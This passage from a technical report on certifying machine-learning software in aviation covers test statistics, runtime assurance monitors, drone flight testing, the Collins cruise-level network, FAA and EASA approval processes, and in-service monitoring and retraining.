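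The FAA nevertheless suggests extensive stress testing of AI components, followed by further tests at system and aircraft level. The two positions are compatible if the developer keeps the stress-test results separate from the results on representative data. Deliberately difficult images can reveal weaknesses, while a representative sample lets the developer estimate how often those weaknesses will matter. An error rate calculated from both sets combined would not describe performance on either one.

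A random test sample can easily miss rare combinations of conditions. Suppose low sun affects one image in 20, standing water one in 10 and worn paint one in 50, and that they occur independently. All three will appear together in one image in 10,000, so a random sample of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of containing no such image. If the combination matters, the developer has to collect images of it deliberately.

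Some faults cause errors too rarely for any practical test to reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

The conditions can also change after the test. For example, a camera lens may get scratched, an airport may replace its signs, or an airline may begin to carry heavier loads. Engineers call this drift, and no test before release can rule it out. The network still gives the same answer to the same input, but the mix of inputs has changed, so the error rate measured in the test may no longer hold.

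### Why theoretical bounds seldom help

The simple generalisation bound for the altitude network had a margin of only 0.39 percentage points because it used 100,000 independent test cases. Developers would like to calculate such a bound from the training data so that they need fewer separate test cases, but this is much harder.

Before the test begins, the developer has fixed one network, and the bound has to hold only for that one. Training, by contrast, picks a network because it does well on the training data. A bound based on those data has to hold for every network that training might have picked. For a network with *W* weights, each stored in *b* bits, there are 2^(*bW*) possibilities. A standard formula then gives a margin, at 95% confidence and with *n* training examples, of

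√((*bW* × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2*n*)

For a small network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each and 100,000 training examples, the margin is 53 percentage points. If the network failed on 0.5% of its training examples, the developer could conclude only that it would fail on fewer than about 54% of new ones. Reducing the margin to one point would take 277 million examples. Researchers have found tighter formulas, but these are often still too loose to support a useful requirement for the large networks that process images.

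Even a good bound depends on inputs in service following the same distribution as those identified during development, which nobody can prove by calculation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition an essential prerequisite. The report describes a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. The project's example is a network that spots other aircraft in camera images.

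Cima and colleagues also warn that developers can invalidate a bound by testing several models on the same data without careful control. If a team tests 20 networks on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, the simple margin grows from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points. The wider margin is valid only if the team finalized all 20 networks before the test. If the team studies the failures and retrains, as the runway sign team did, no simple correction applies and it needs fresh test data.

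EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) has looked for practical methods, but for a low-criticality function a large independent test is usually simpler and gives a stronger result than a bound calculated from the training data.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor can catch some of what the tests miss. The simplest kind checks each input against a limit. It might reject an aircraft weight below 42 tonnes because the altitude network's data start there. But checking inputs separately misses unusual combinations. A low weight and a very strong headwind may each be within limits even though the training data never contained the two together. Detecting this requires comparing the combined inputs with the data as a whole, which the autoencoder in the Stuttgart lighting system was meant to do.

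Redman and colleagues describe a more complete design called runtime assurance, in which a switch hands over to a simpler fallback when the monitor detects a problem. The monitor may check the effect on the aircraft, such as its distance from an obstacle, or compare the network's internal data with a reference model.

Checking the effect is usually more practical. Redman and colleagues consider an image classifier that has to be right 93% of the time. A monitor can't readily confirm this in flight, because it would need the right answer for each image, but it can check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from everything around it, whatever the classifier reports. This limits the harm when the classifier is wrong, though it doesn't show that the classifier works.

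Running the monitor in the background saves computing power, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a problem. Several monitors may also respond to the same event with conflicting actions.

A monitor's effectiveness is also hard to measure, because a good network makes few errors for it to catch. If the taxiway classifier made 14 mistakes and the monitor caught 13, its success rate would be 93%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 99.8%. The developer could create artificial errors to enlarge the sample, but they might be easier to detect than real ones.

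The developer also cannot assume that the network and its monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are difficult, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely.

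The FAA asks why these designs do not use the fallback as the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. It also asks whether the monitor's model of correct behaviour is right, and how confident anyone can be in the fallback.

The fallback can be safe but less useful than the trained component. When the altitude network's display goes blank, pilots return to their performance tables, and the flight is just as safe but may burn more fuel. Redman and colleagues give similar examples, in which a complex function improves fuel efficiency or ride smoothness, but a conventional channel can fly the aircraft alone.

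Runtime assurance is weaker for functions that only machine learning can perform. If no conventional program can recognise a vehicle on the runway, the system has no equivalent fallback, and the monitor may have nothing reliable to compare with the network's output. Runtime assurance therefore works best where the aircraft could manage without the network, as with many advisory functions. It is much less useful to a company that wants a network to take over the pilot's visual lookout.

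### Flight tests for small drones

The FAA relies most heavily on testing when it approves certain small drones through its durability and reliability process, which the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as the first of its kind in the world. The manufacturer flies the finished drone for many hours across its full range of operations, testing the software together with the motors, batteries and radio links.

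The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) apply this process to Wing's Hummingbird, a delivery drone that weighs about 15 pounds (7 kg). It flies up to 400 feet above the ground, at up to 68 knots, over people and out of its pilot's sight. One pilot may supervise up to 20 drones. The FAA does not expect the durability and reliability test to include analytical evaluation, whereas DO-178C requires analysis and records. The criteria also require work beyond this test, such as a security assessment and a planned response to a lost radio link.

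ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) sets out who can use this approach and how. The main conditions are:

- The drone is electric, stays within 400 feet of the ground and has a kinetic energy of no more than 25,000 foot-pounds (34 kilojoules). By a simple calculation, the Hummingbird at full speed has about an eighth of that.
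- It does not fly over open-air assemblies or into known icing, and each pilot controls no more than 20 drones.
- The manufacturer has finished development and keeps the hardware and software unchanged during the demonstration.
- At least three drones take part, and their crews follow the published flight and maintenance manuals.
- No failure leads to a loss of flight, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone.

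Separate tests induce likely failures, such as losing satellite navigation or the radio link. The drone passes if it stays under control and inside its area.

Under the FAA's criteria for the Hummingbird, the number of test flight hours depends on the reliability that the manufacturer proposes to show. By the zero-failure limit, ruling out a loss rate above one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a loss, and ruling out a rate above one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000. Three drones flying continuously would take about six weeks to reach 3,000 hours, so a real programme would take longer or use more aircraft.

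By comparison, the federal rule for conventional aircraft, as quoted by the repair-station trade association ARSA (2025), calls for at least 150 hours of flight tests, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. By the same arithmetic, 150 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one per 50 hours. The drone has to rely much more on flight tests than these aircraft do, because most of their assurance comes from design analysis and development records.

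Using more drones shortens the programme, but it also shortens the service life that the tests can support for essential parts, because the FAA bases that life on the failure-free hours of the drone that has flown longest. Thirty drones that fly 100 hours each provide as much evidence about random software failures as three that fly 1,000 hours each, but they support a much shorter life for a motor.

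Manufacturers objected to the treatment of failures. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that one failure should not automatically restart the count if the manufacturer finds the cause and proves a remedy. The FAA replied that it would decide based on how much redesign was needed and might reset the hours to zero. It also refused to overlook unplanned landings in places that happen to be safe, because the test measures reliability, not the consequences of failure.

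Littlewood and Strigini's work supports the FAA's caution. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and only a long failure-free run afterwards can give confidence that it did not. This applies especially to a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of failure can change its output for any input. A manufacturer would therefore have good reason to finish training before starting the flights that count towards the test.

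Flight hours are poor evidence for functions that the drone seldom needs. Suppose a network detects other aircraft, and the drone meets only 30 of them in 3,000 hours. If it avoids them all, the test shows that it fails in fewer than about 10% of encounters, not fewer than one in a thousand. The FAA requires manufacturers that want credit for such a feature to demonstrate it by test. To do so convincingly, a manufacturer would have to arrange hundreds of encounters, from different directions and in different light, and count each encounter, rather than each hour, as a trial.

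## Choosing a route and agreeing it with the authority

An applicant can justify a trained network in a low-criticality function in four main ways.

| Route | What the applicant needs | What remains unshown | Functions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing standard at Level D | Written requirements that testers can check; a frozen network built into the program as constants | Whether the training data were sound; how the network behaves on inputs nobody tried | Harmless functions, especially those that imitate an existing calculation |
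| Argument about the product | A complete list of harmful failures, evidence for each claim, and reviewers who are willing to judge the reasoning | Any harmful behaviour that nobody thought of | Functions at a low level whose failure could still do harm; single objectives that the applicant cannot meet as written |
| Process for machine learning | A stated operational design domain, controlled data, training records, and the authority's agreement to use unfinished guidance | Whether a well-documented process produced a good network | Functions that interpret images; companies that want to move on to Level C |
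| Direct testing | Many independent cases that resemble service, and a way to judge each answer | Conditions missing from the tests; failures too rare to appear in them | Functions that are cheap to test in bulk; complete small drones |

Applicants can combine these routes. DO-178C usually still covers the conventional code around the network, except on small drones that the FAA approves by flight testing. If an advisory function's worst output is harmless, a sensible combination is DO-178C at Level D, the data checks from the machine-learning process, and a test large enough to support a stated error rate. A short argument can then address any single objective that is hard to meet.

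Combining routes adds less confidence if they all rely on the same data. For example, if one contractor labelled all the images and misunderstood what counts as a wet runway, the requirements-based tests, the measured error rate and the data coverage chart will all be wrong in the same way.

A company can also avoid the problem by using conventional software. Reliable Robotics, which is automating a Cessna cargo aircraft, keeps AI out of its flight-critical systems for now. Its vice president Brandon Suarez, quoted in Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, calls certifying AI "basically a non‑starter for a startup company" because there are no rules or standards to follow. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports from an industry panel that Joby Aviation, a developer of electric air taxis, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy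 system: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Joby's Jean-Guillaume Durand explained there that everything else in the system relies on classical methods.

### The recommended-cruise-level function

The altitude network in the earlier examples is invented, but it resembles Recommended Cruise Level, a real function from Collins Aerospace. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to approve it. Co-author Darren Cofer works for Collins, so the account is partly the company's own.

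A jet generally burns less fuel at higher altitudes, until the air becomes too thin for its weight. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the best altitude rises, though strong winds can make a different altitude more efficient. A conventional program can look for the best altitude by estimating fuel use at many altitudes, which takes a lot of computing. Collins replaced its computationally intensive algorithm with a compact neural network that suggests an altitude to the pilot.

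The neural network gave pilots nothing new. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told the panel covered by Evans that the company started with a modest function to test the certification path itself. Collins and the FAA classified the function at Level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always decides. This let them work out what evidence a neural network needs with little risk to flights.

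Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper, an informal technical summary, with three kinds of information:

- The network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain.
- The training data and process: how Collins collected and selected the data, which tools it used and which settings it chose.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

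After more than a year of work, the two sides agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

The issue paper sets out how Collins can show compliance, but it does not approve a finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network, but they do not report that any aircraft carries the function. They also do not give the network's size, its error rate or the number of test cases. Another company can copy the general approach but would have to propose its own thresholds.

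### No discount for being a small part

The FAA did not give the network less scrutiny than the larger program, although an applicant might argue for this because the network was only one component. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the decision to the caution of the FAA, which requires a neural network to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system until the agency has more experience.

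At Level D, the decision was almost unavoidable because the only lower level, E, has no objectives. Lowering the network's level would have left it with no assurance at all. It would also have let developers avoid scrutiny by wrapping a network in conventional code, even if the network determined every answer the pilot saw.

Collins may have provided more evidence than a conventional program would need. Level D does not require anyone to describe how programmers arrived at their code, but the white paper explained where the training data came from and how Collins trained the network. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* oppose higher safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. The Collins project is consistent with this principle if the principle concerns the level of safety,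 but less clearly so if it concerns the amount of paperwork. The extra evidence seems reasonable for a first project, because the FAA did not yet know from experience which parts it could do without.

### Why it was an easy case

In its roadmap, the FAA plans to study three common uses of AI: quickly solving equations that would otherwise take too long to solve in flight, recognising characteristics of an image, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings. The cruise-level function belongs to the first group, which is by far the easiest to assess.

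Its greatest advantage is that Collins could compare the network with an existing method. If the conventional calculation took ten seconds, 100 computers could produce 864,000 correct answers in a day. A person who labels one image every 30 seconds would need 900 eight-hour days to label that many. Testers can also calculate the right answer for a rare condition, such as maximum weight on an exceptionally cold day, instead of finding or creating an image of it.

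The inputs to a calculation like this, such as weight, temperature and wind speed, are numbers with known limits. A simplified version with three inputs and 100 values of each would have a million combinations, and 100 computers could check them all in a little over a day. Real wind forecasts cover many places and altitudes, so a real function would have more inputs and the testers would have to check a sample of the combinations. They could still state the input limits clearly and check whether a given flight is within them.

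A camera function usually lacks these advantages. Jon Damush, who now heads the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel that his former company, Iris Automation, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train software that detects other aircraft optically. Durand added that Joby has to show that its training data represent all the conditions of use, including weather, lighting and geometry. He considers this hard but manageable.

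The pilot's role differs too. With cruise-level advice, the pilot sees a number to compare with other information. A traffic detector can fail by showing nothing, and the pilot may then not realise that a check is needed. Even a correct alert leaves little time. If two light aircraft fly towards each other at 120 knots each, they close at about 120 metres per second, so a detection at two kilometres gives the pilots roughly 16 seconds to find each other and turn.

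### Features that make a use acceptable

Five features account for most of the difference between an easy case and a hard one. The table compares these features for the cruise-level function, the sign reader that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel studied, and a camera used to detect other aircraft.

| Feature | Cruise-level advice | Reading airport signs aloud | Detecting aircraft by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
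| Severity of failure | Level D | Level D, if pilots keep looking at the signs | Level C in one company's plan |
| Time for a person to check | Minutes | Seconds | Seconds, or no prompt to check if the system misses the aircraft |
| Reference answer | An existing calculation | A person's label, or the known text in a simulator | A person's label, or the recorded position of the other aircraft |
| Domain that can be described | Ranges of numbers | Partly: distance, angle, light and weather | With difficulty: any aircraft against any background |
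| Independent fallback | Performance tables | The pilot's own view and the airport chart | The pilot's lookout, and radio position reports from aircraft that send them |

Severity matters most, because it determines how much the other four have to achieve. Collins is also experimenting with "Galley AI", which uses optical sensors in the cabin to track supplies, open latches and passengers' needs. According to Aerospace America, the company rates its projects by complexity and criticality, and concentrates early uses of AI where criticality is low. Counting meals from images may be difficult, but a wrong count does little harm. Open latches need more care, because if the crew came to rely on the system, a missed latch could let heavy equipment move during turbulence and injure someone.

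Extra time to review an answer helps only if the person can judge it. A pilot might have ten minutes to consider a suggested altitude but no practical way to know that another would save 2% more fuel. The pilot can confirm that the suggestion is safe to fly, which is enough to limit harm, but the airline must rely on tests to show that the function saves fuel. An applicant should therefore state which errors the person will catch and which they will miss.

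A single method can provide both a reference answer for the developer before release and a fallback for the crew in flight if it is fast enough, but a method that fast weakens the case for using a network at all. In the Collins project, the conventional algorithm was computationally demanding to run in the aircraft but could still produce correct answers on the ground. Such an algorithm is probably common for functions that approximate a calculation and rare for those that interpret images.

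Describing the domain takes work even when the inputs are numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* tested a method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The method produced a more detailed domain than earlier descriptions of the same use. Those descriptions left out detail even though the function is well studied and its inputs are numerical, so people are likely to leave out more when the input is a view of the sky.

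Strength in one feature can sometimes make up for weakness in another. No formula can supply reference answers for a sign reader, but pilots can see the sign themselves. A function without a pilot to check it might qualify if a conventional program limits its output. Lacking both reference answers and a fallback is much harder to make up for, because the developer cannot easily measure the error rate and the crew cannot easily recover from errors.

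### A comparison from general functional safety

Other industries have tried to sort uses of AI in a similar way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, is an international technical report on electronic systems that keep machinery and other equipment safe, such as a device that stops a robot when a person comes near. It classifies each application by the role of the AI and by how well existing methods can assure the technology.

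There are six usage levels for the role of the AI. The aviation examples below are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions | Checking a sensor for faults while a conventional program decides what to do |
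| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Helping to write braking software |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function without automated decisions | Helping to write software for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Suggesting altitudes close to a limit that another system protects |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Counting meals on an isolated cabin computer |

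Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover Class II technology, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. Nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for Class III, so Class III technology makes sense only where it cannot affect safety.

The cruise-level network would probably have usage level C, or D if Collins could show that the network's advice has no effect on any safety function. It resembles Class II technology, because Collins and the FAA agreed on evidence that existing guidance does not require. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a Level D network can meet DO-178C as written, which would put the same kind of network in Class I. A technology's class depends partly on how much the relevant standard requires, as well as on what engineers understand about the technology.

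These labels are easy to confuse with aviation's software levels and EASA's AI levels. Functional safety standards deal with the severity of an accident through separate integrity levels, so the usage levels don't measure it. An aviation applicant can still use the two-part classification to check whether a safeguard separates the network from anything important.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains information rather than requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it can with DO-178C. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, TS 22440, with planned parts on requirements, guidance and examples. The FAA wants the aviation community to consider standards from other fields, but an applicant would still need the agency's agreement before relying on one.

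### Issue papers, review items and special conditions

When existing guidance does not settle a certification question, the FAA can open an issue paper. It typically contains the question, its background, the FAA's position, the applicant's position and a conclusion. The FAA and the applicant revise it until they agree. Its purpose, according to the FAA order quoted in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), is to document "the negotiation and resolution of certification issues".

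For a new aircraft, issue paper G-1 identifies the airworthiness standards the aircraft must meet, G-2 covers how the applicant will show compliance, and G-3 covers environmental requirements. According to Inman and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, G-1 takes longest for unusual aircraft because the designer and the FAA exchange proposals repeatedly and the designer has to submit large amounts of data. Collins had a narrower task, because the standards for its equipment already existed and only the means of compliance was new.

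EASA's equivalent is the Certification Review Item. If the existing certification specifications do not adequately cover a new feature, EASA can also impose a special condition, which is an additional requirement. The FAA uses special conditions too and expects them to inform later projects.

EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes. EASA wrote it after companies proposed including neural networks in systems they wanted to certify. It requires the applicant to plan the development around the first version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning and show compliance with every applicable objective in it, which makes those objectives binding on the project.

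EASA's stated reason was that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explaining the system's output or assessing its ethics. It did not claim that the general rules on safe equipment were inadequate for neural networks. The FAA also expects those rules to be adequate for learned software, so the agencies disagree less about the basic safety requirement than about what else an applicant should have to show.

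Ethics is the clearest example. The FAA leaves the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap and considers bias only when it affects safety, for example if a system for monitoring pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others. The Aerospace Industries Association considers bias and discrimination important but outside the responsibility of aviation safety regulators. A company that wants approval in both Europe and the United States may therefore need an ethics assessment for Europe that the FAA would not require.

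### Starting from projects or from guidance

The FAA prefers to start from individual projects, whereas EASA started from published guidance. The FAA thinks AI varies so much that a single guideline on evidence might not be feasible, usable or appropriate for every application. Working from real projects should also keep the criteria in proportion to the uses that companies propose.

The FAA's approach suited Collins because the company had a simple function, experienced certification staff and enough money to spend more than a year on a test case. The FAA and Collins did not have to settle how to measure image quality or how to explain a network's decision to a passenger, because neither issue was relevant to the function. Under broad guidance, Collins might have had to explain why many objectives did not apply to a function that recommends an altitude.

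The approach works less well for the next company. Issue papers often contain confidential design details and are not normally public, so the next company may have to negotiate questions that the FAA has already settled with someone else. The FAA can apply what it learned, but the company cannot plan or budget around an agreement it cannot see. Suarez's complaint about the lack of rules is therefore reasonable, even though the Collins project shows that a company can get approval without them.

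Applicants can plan more easily under EASA's approach because they can read the objectives before they collect data. Images or records missed at that stage may be expensive to replace later. The objectives also cover functions that interpret images, where the Collins project offers little help. However, EASA wrote them before it had much experience of approved products, and it asked for some evidence, such as generalisation bounds, before practical methods of producing it were available at every level.

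Industry opinion tends to favour the FAA's method, but not always its results. The Aerospace Industries Association wants regulators to start with low-risk uses, judge the whole system instead of the model, and add rules only where there is a gap, which closely matches the FAA's principles. Evans reports that the panel's moderator, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, also preferred building on concrete examples to regulating every possibility in advance. The trade publication The Air Current welcomed the roadmap for making the FAA's position clear, but judged that the FAA had long since ceded leadership on AI to EASA.

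These views come mostly from established companies and former regulators, who can handle a negotiation better than a small company can. The FAA's approach seems better for the first few products of a given kind, and EASA's for later ones. Publishing the agreed criteria, without the confidential details, would give later applicants much of what they lack under the FAA's approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly recommend more detailed issue papers and review items for common uses of AI, so that everyone can see what the agencies expect.

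Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that differing demands could force companies to certify the same system twice. The United States and the European Union have an agreement under which each can accept the other's certification findings, and the researchers suggest using it for AI and running joint pilot projects. Until then, they advise companies to build modular machine-learning components that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. This protects a company that plans to sell in both markets, but it could subject a harmless function to the combined demands of both agencies.

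### What to bring to the first meeting

Both agencies want applicants to raise any use of AI early. For a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA drew up questions for first discussions and suggested using informal technical meetings to avoid late surprises. It advises that authorities, before discussing the approval route in detail, ask an applicant for the function's purpose, its limits, the human role, the data sources, the test evidence and the plan for monitoring the system in service.

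Collins's white paper covered most of this list. For a Level D function, the applicant could answer all six points in a few pages, but the wording should be specific. "Assists the pilot" is too vague for the authority to assess, while "shows one suggested cruising altitude, has no connection to the autopilot, and goes blank if any input is outside its range" gives an engineer enough detail to judge the worst outcome. EASA also suggests asking what the system should not be used for, which may reveal uses that would need a higher level.

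The applicant should also bring a proposed performance threshold and the reasoning behind it. How good a machine must be when it takes over a task from a person is one of the hardest open questions, according to Anna Dietrich, a standards consultant quoted by Aerospace America. People have never agreed on a numerical reliability for human crews, and they forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. The threshold is easier to set if the network replaces a calculation. Collins could measure its network against the old algorithm, whereas a company with a traffic detector may first have to measure how often pilots miss other aircraft.

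### Reforming the issue paper process

Manufacturers of new types of aircraft complained to Congress in December 2025 that the FAA lacked identified standards and that its certification process was not transparent. Senators introduced the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act two months later. It covers advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis. Inman and colleagues describe its main effects on issue papers:

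- The FAA would have 180 days to publish a plan for improving the process, including stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address.
- It would have 270 days to set expected time ranges for the main steps, including its own replies.
- It would have to determine how far applicants can use industry standards to show compliance.

A Senate committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July 2026, with three votes against. In early August, the bill was waiting for a full Senate vote, and the House version was still in committee.

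The bill might help applicants with machine learning less than its title suggests. The committee made the timelines non-binding, and the FAA could exclude complex issues from them, which might well include neural networks. The bill also concerns the certification of aircraft, engines and propellers for air mobility, so a supplier of advisory equipment for existing airliners would benefit only indirectly. Stable policy on common subjects would probably help such a supplier more than a timetable.

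### What the agencies have issued and approved

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned four kinds of document that would gradually turn experience into general guidance.

| Document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask applicants to disclose any AI in their systems or in the preparation of their documents, and to discuss a certification path early | Draft in late 2024 |
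| Policy memo | List considerations that the FAA and an applicant can use as a starting point for an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Record stable policy for particular uses, based on several issue papers | Early 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | Give settled guidance, harmonised with other authorities | None |

It is unclear whether the FAA has issued any of these documents. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, so the agency was not consulting the public on any of them. It may have finished one or kept a draft internal. Each position paper also needs several similar projects to draw on, but companies may be reluctant to start projects without clearer policy.

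EASA's progress is also hard to confirm. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that its framework would allow a first certification in 2025 of a system that assists a human operator (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists its recent guidance, proposed rules and research but mentions no approvals. A first approval would have been an obvious achievement to include, but the omission does not prove that there were none.

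Daedalean's schedule shows how long the work can take for a camera function. The Swiss company, which worked with EASA on neural networks, applied in December 2021 for a certificate to add its traffic detection system to existing aircraft. The company says the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a review item in April 2022. It then planned to certify the system at Level C in 2023 and to have a landing system ready to control an aircraft directly, at Level B, in 2024.

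In an August 2025 interview, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was still aiming to certify the first product by the end of the year. He said that both agencies had provided guidance and that the key was a large volume of good data. The company had divided the world into regions and was flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over Europe and the United States to collect images of landscapes from deserts to mountains.

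The two projects are not directly comparable, because Daedalean aimed for a higher level and a finished product. But the difference in their data still matters, because Collins could calculate its reference answers, while Daedalean had to fly to the places its system would see. Both agencies had opened formal discussions with Daedalean within about four months of its application, so a slow start to those discussions cannot explain most of the delay. A company planning a camera function should probably allow more time for collecting evidence than for agreeing on what to collect.

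## Monitoring, updating and moving to higher levels

An approval covers one version of a function, used in a stated way under stated conditions, and any of these can change afterwards. In its roadmap, the FAA places the monitoring of learned software in the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, which already deals with problems in conventional equipment. The designer has to consider the conditions the product will meet over its life, and the programme handles any later departure from them. EASA gives more detail on what to record and who should use the records.

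### What to record

EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The table applies them to the hypothetical altitude network.

| Who uses the data | Purpose | Example | Type of recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline | Check that crews use the system safely | How often pilots accept a suggestion, and how quickly | Ordinary storage |
| The company that designed the system | Detect unexpected behaviour and conditions that differ from the design assumptions | Every input and suggestion, with the software version | Ordinary storage |
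| Accident investigators | Reconstruct what the system and the crew did | The sequence of inputs, suggestions and crew actions before the event | Crash-protected, like the flight recorders on large aeroplanes |

Recording should start automatically by the time the system begins to operate and continue until it stops. The data should let an analyst determine when each deviation happened, how large it was, and which inputs and outputs surrounded it. One recorder can serve more than one purpose. EASA often prefers a separate recorder to one inside the AI system. The designer needs timely access to the data, which usually requires an agreement with the airlines.

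### How a drop in performance would show

EASA wants applicants to choose measures, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Suppose an airline's fleet receives 10,000 altitude suggestions a month, and a computer on the ground recalculates the best altitude for each. The network missed its fuel target in 0.5% of tests, so the company expects about 50 misses a month. It could investigate any month with 72 or more, which chance alone would produce about once in 500 months. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the count would almost certainly reach 72 in the first month.

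The total number of misses can hide a problem that affects only one type of flight. If 100 of the suggestions are for ferry flights and the network starts to miss on 20 of them, the total rises only to about 70 and reaches the threshold in fewer than half of all months. If the company counted ferry flights separately, the 20 misses would be obvious, because it expects at most one.

Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. EASA expects the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. If the airline begins to carry more cargo, flights above 75 tonnes might rise from 2% to 15% of all flights. Every weight would still be within the permitted 42 to 79 tonnes, so a range check would not detect the change, but the network would more often receive weights for which it had few training examples.

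Comparing the network with the old calculation cannot reveal an error they share. For networks that approximate a more detailed model, EASA asks developers to establish how accurate that model is. In service, the company can also compare predicted fuel use with the fuel the aircraft burned.

A camera function has no calculation to check its output against, so the company can have people label a random sample of recorded images, or look for successive images that produced conflicting answers. EASA also expects the system to report a confidence level with its output, but this gives little warning if the network gives wrong answers with high confidence, as the Stuttgart classifier often did.

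### Who has to act

Under the European airworthiness rules that EASA cites, the company holding the design approval collects and analyses service data, and reports and investigates potentially unsafe conditions. The authority decides whether a condition is unsafe, what action is needed and how soon. It can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the problem.

Few problems with a harmless advisory function should get that far. If the altitude network starts to waste fuel, the airline can switch it off while the company works on a correction. The company's more important task is to check that the failure is still minor, by updating the original safety assessment with service data.

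The company should also watch for deliberate interference. EASA warns that protection against attack may weaken faster in a machine-learning system than in standard aviation technology. EASA's 2026 list of questions for authorities to ask about systems in service includes both cyber threats and misuse.

### Why retraining means new assurance

The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned component. When a programmer corrects one line of conventional code, engineers can work out which functions use it and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can change every weight, and each weight can affect the outputs for many inputs, so developers cannot assume that retraining affects only the cases they wanted to improve.

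Suppose the old altitude network missed its target in 500 of 100,000 test cases and the new one misses in 400. A case-by-case comparison might show that the new version corrects 350 of the old misses but adds 250 new ones. If most of the new misses are on ferry flights, the update has lowered the overall miss rate but made the network perform worse on those flights.

The FAA wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for assuring a revision, and recognises that this work limits how often a company can update. The developer can estimate the work by listing the claims that depended on the old weights, then produce all the evidence for those claims again. For the altitude network, repeating every test is probably less work than arguing that some are unnecessary, because the test cases and correct answers already exist. A camera function may need new flights to collect fresh test images,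 so its developer has more reason to combine several improvements in one release.

Frequent releases also need stricter tests. A test at 95% confidence has about a 5% chance of passing a version whose error rate is right at the limit. If a company tests 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Bringing that chance back to 5% would require about 1.8 times as many error-free test cases for each version.

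### One update and one new processor

Suppose the company adds 20,000 recorded flights above 75 tonnes to cover the airline's heavier flights, then retrains the same network design. Later, the supplier stops making the processor, and the company moves the network to a new processor without changing the weights. The table shows which evidence remains valid after each change, provided the function's use stays the same.

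| Evidence | New data and weights, same network design | Same weights, new processor |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of failures | Survives | Survives, after a check for new effects on other equipment |
| Requirements and operational design domain | Survive if the permitted ranges still apply | Survive |
| Data checks | Survive for the old data; new data need their own | Survive |
| Description of the network design | Survives | Survives |
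| Training record | Start a new one | Survives |
| Accuracy and sensitivity of the trained model | Repeat | Survive |
| Conversion into airborne software | Repeat | Repeat |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Repeat | Repeat |
| Failure-free hours in service | Start again | Support the model's accuracy, but not the new processor |

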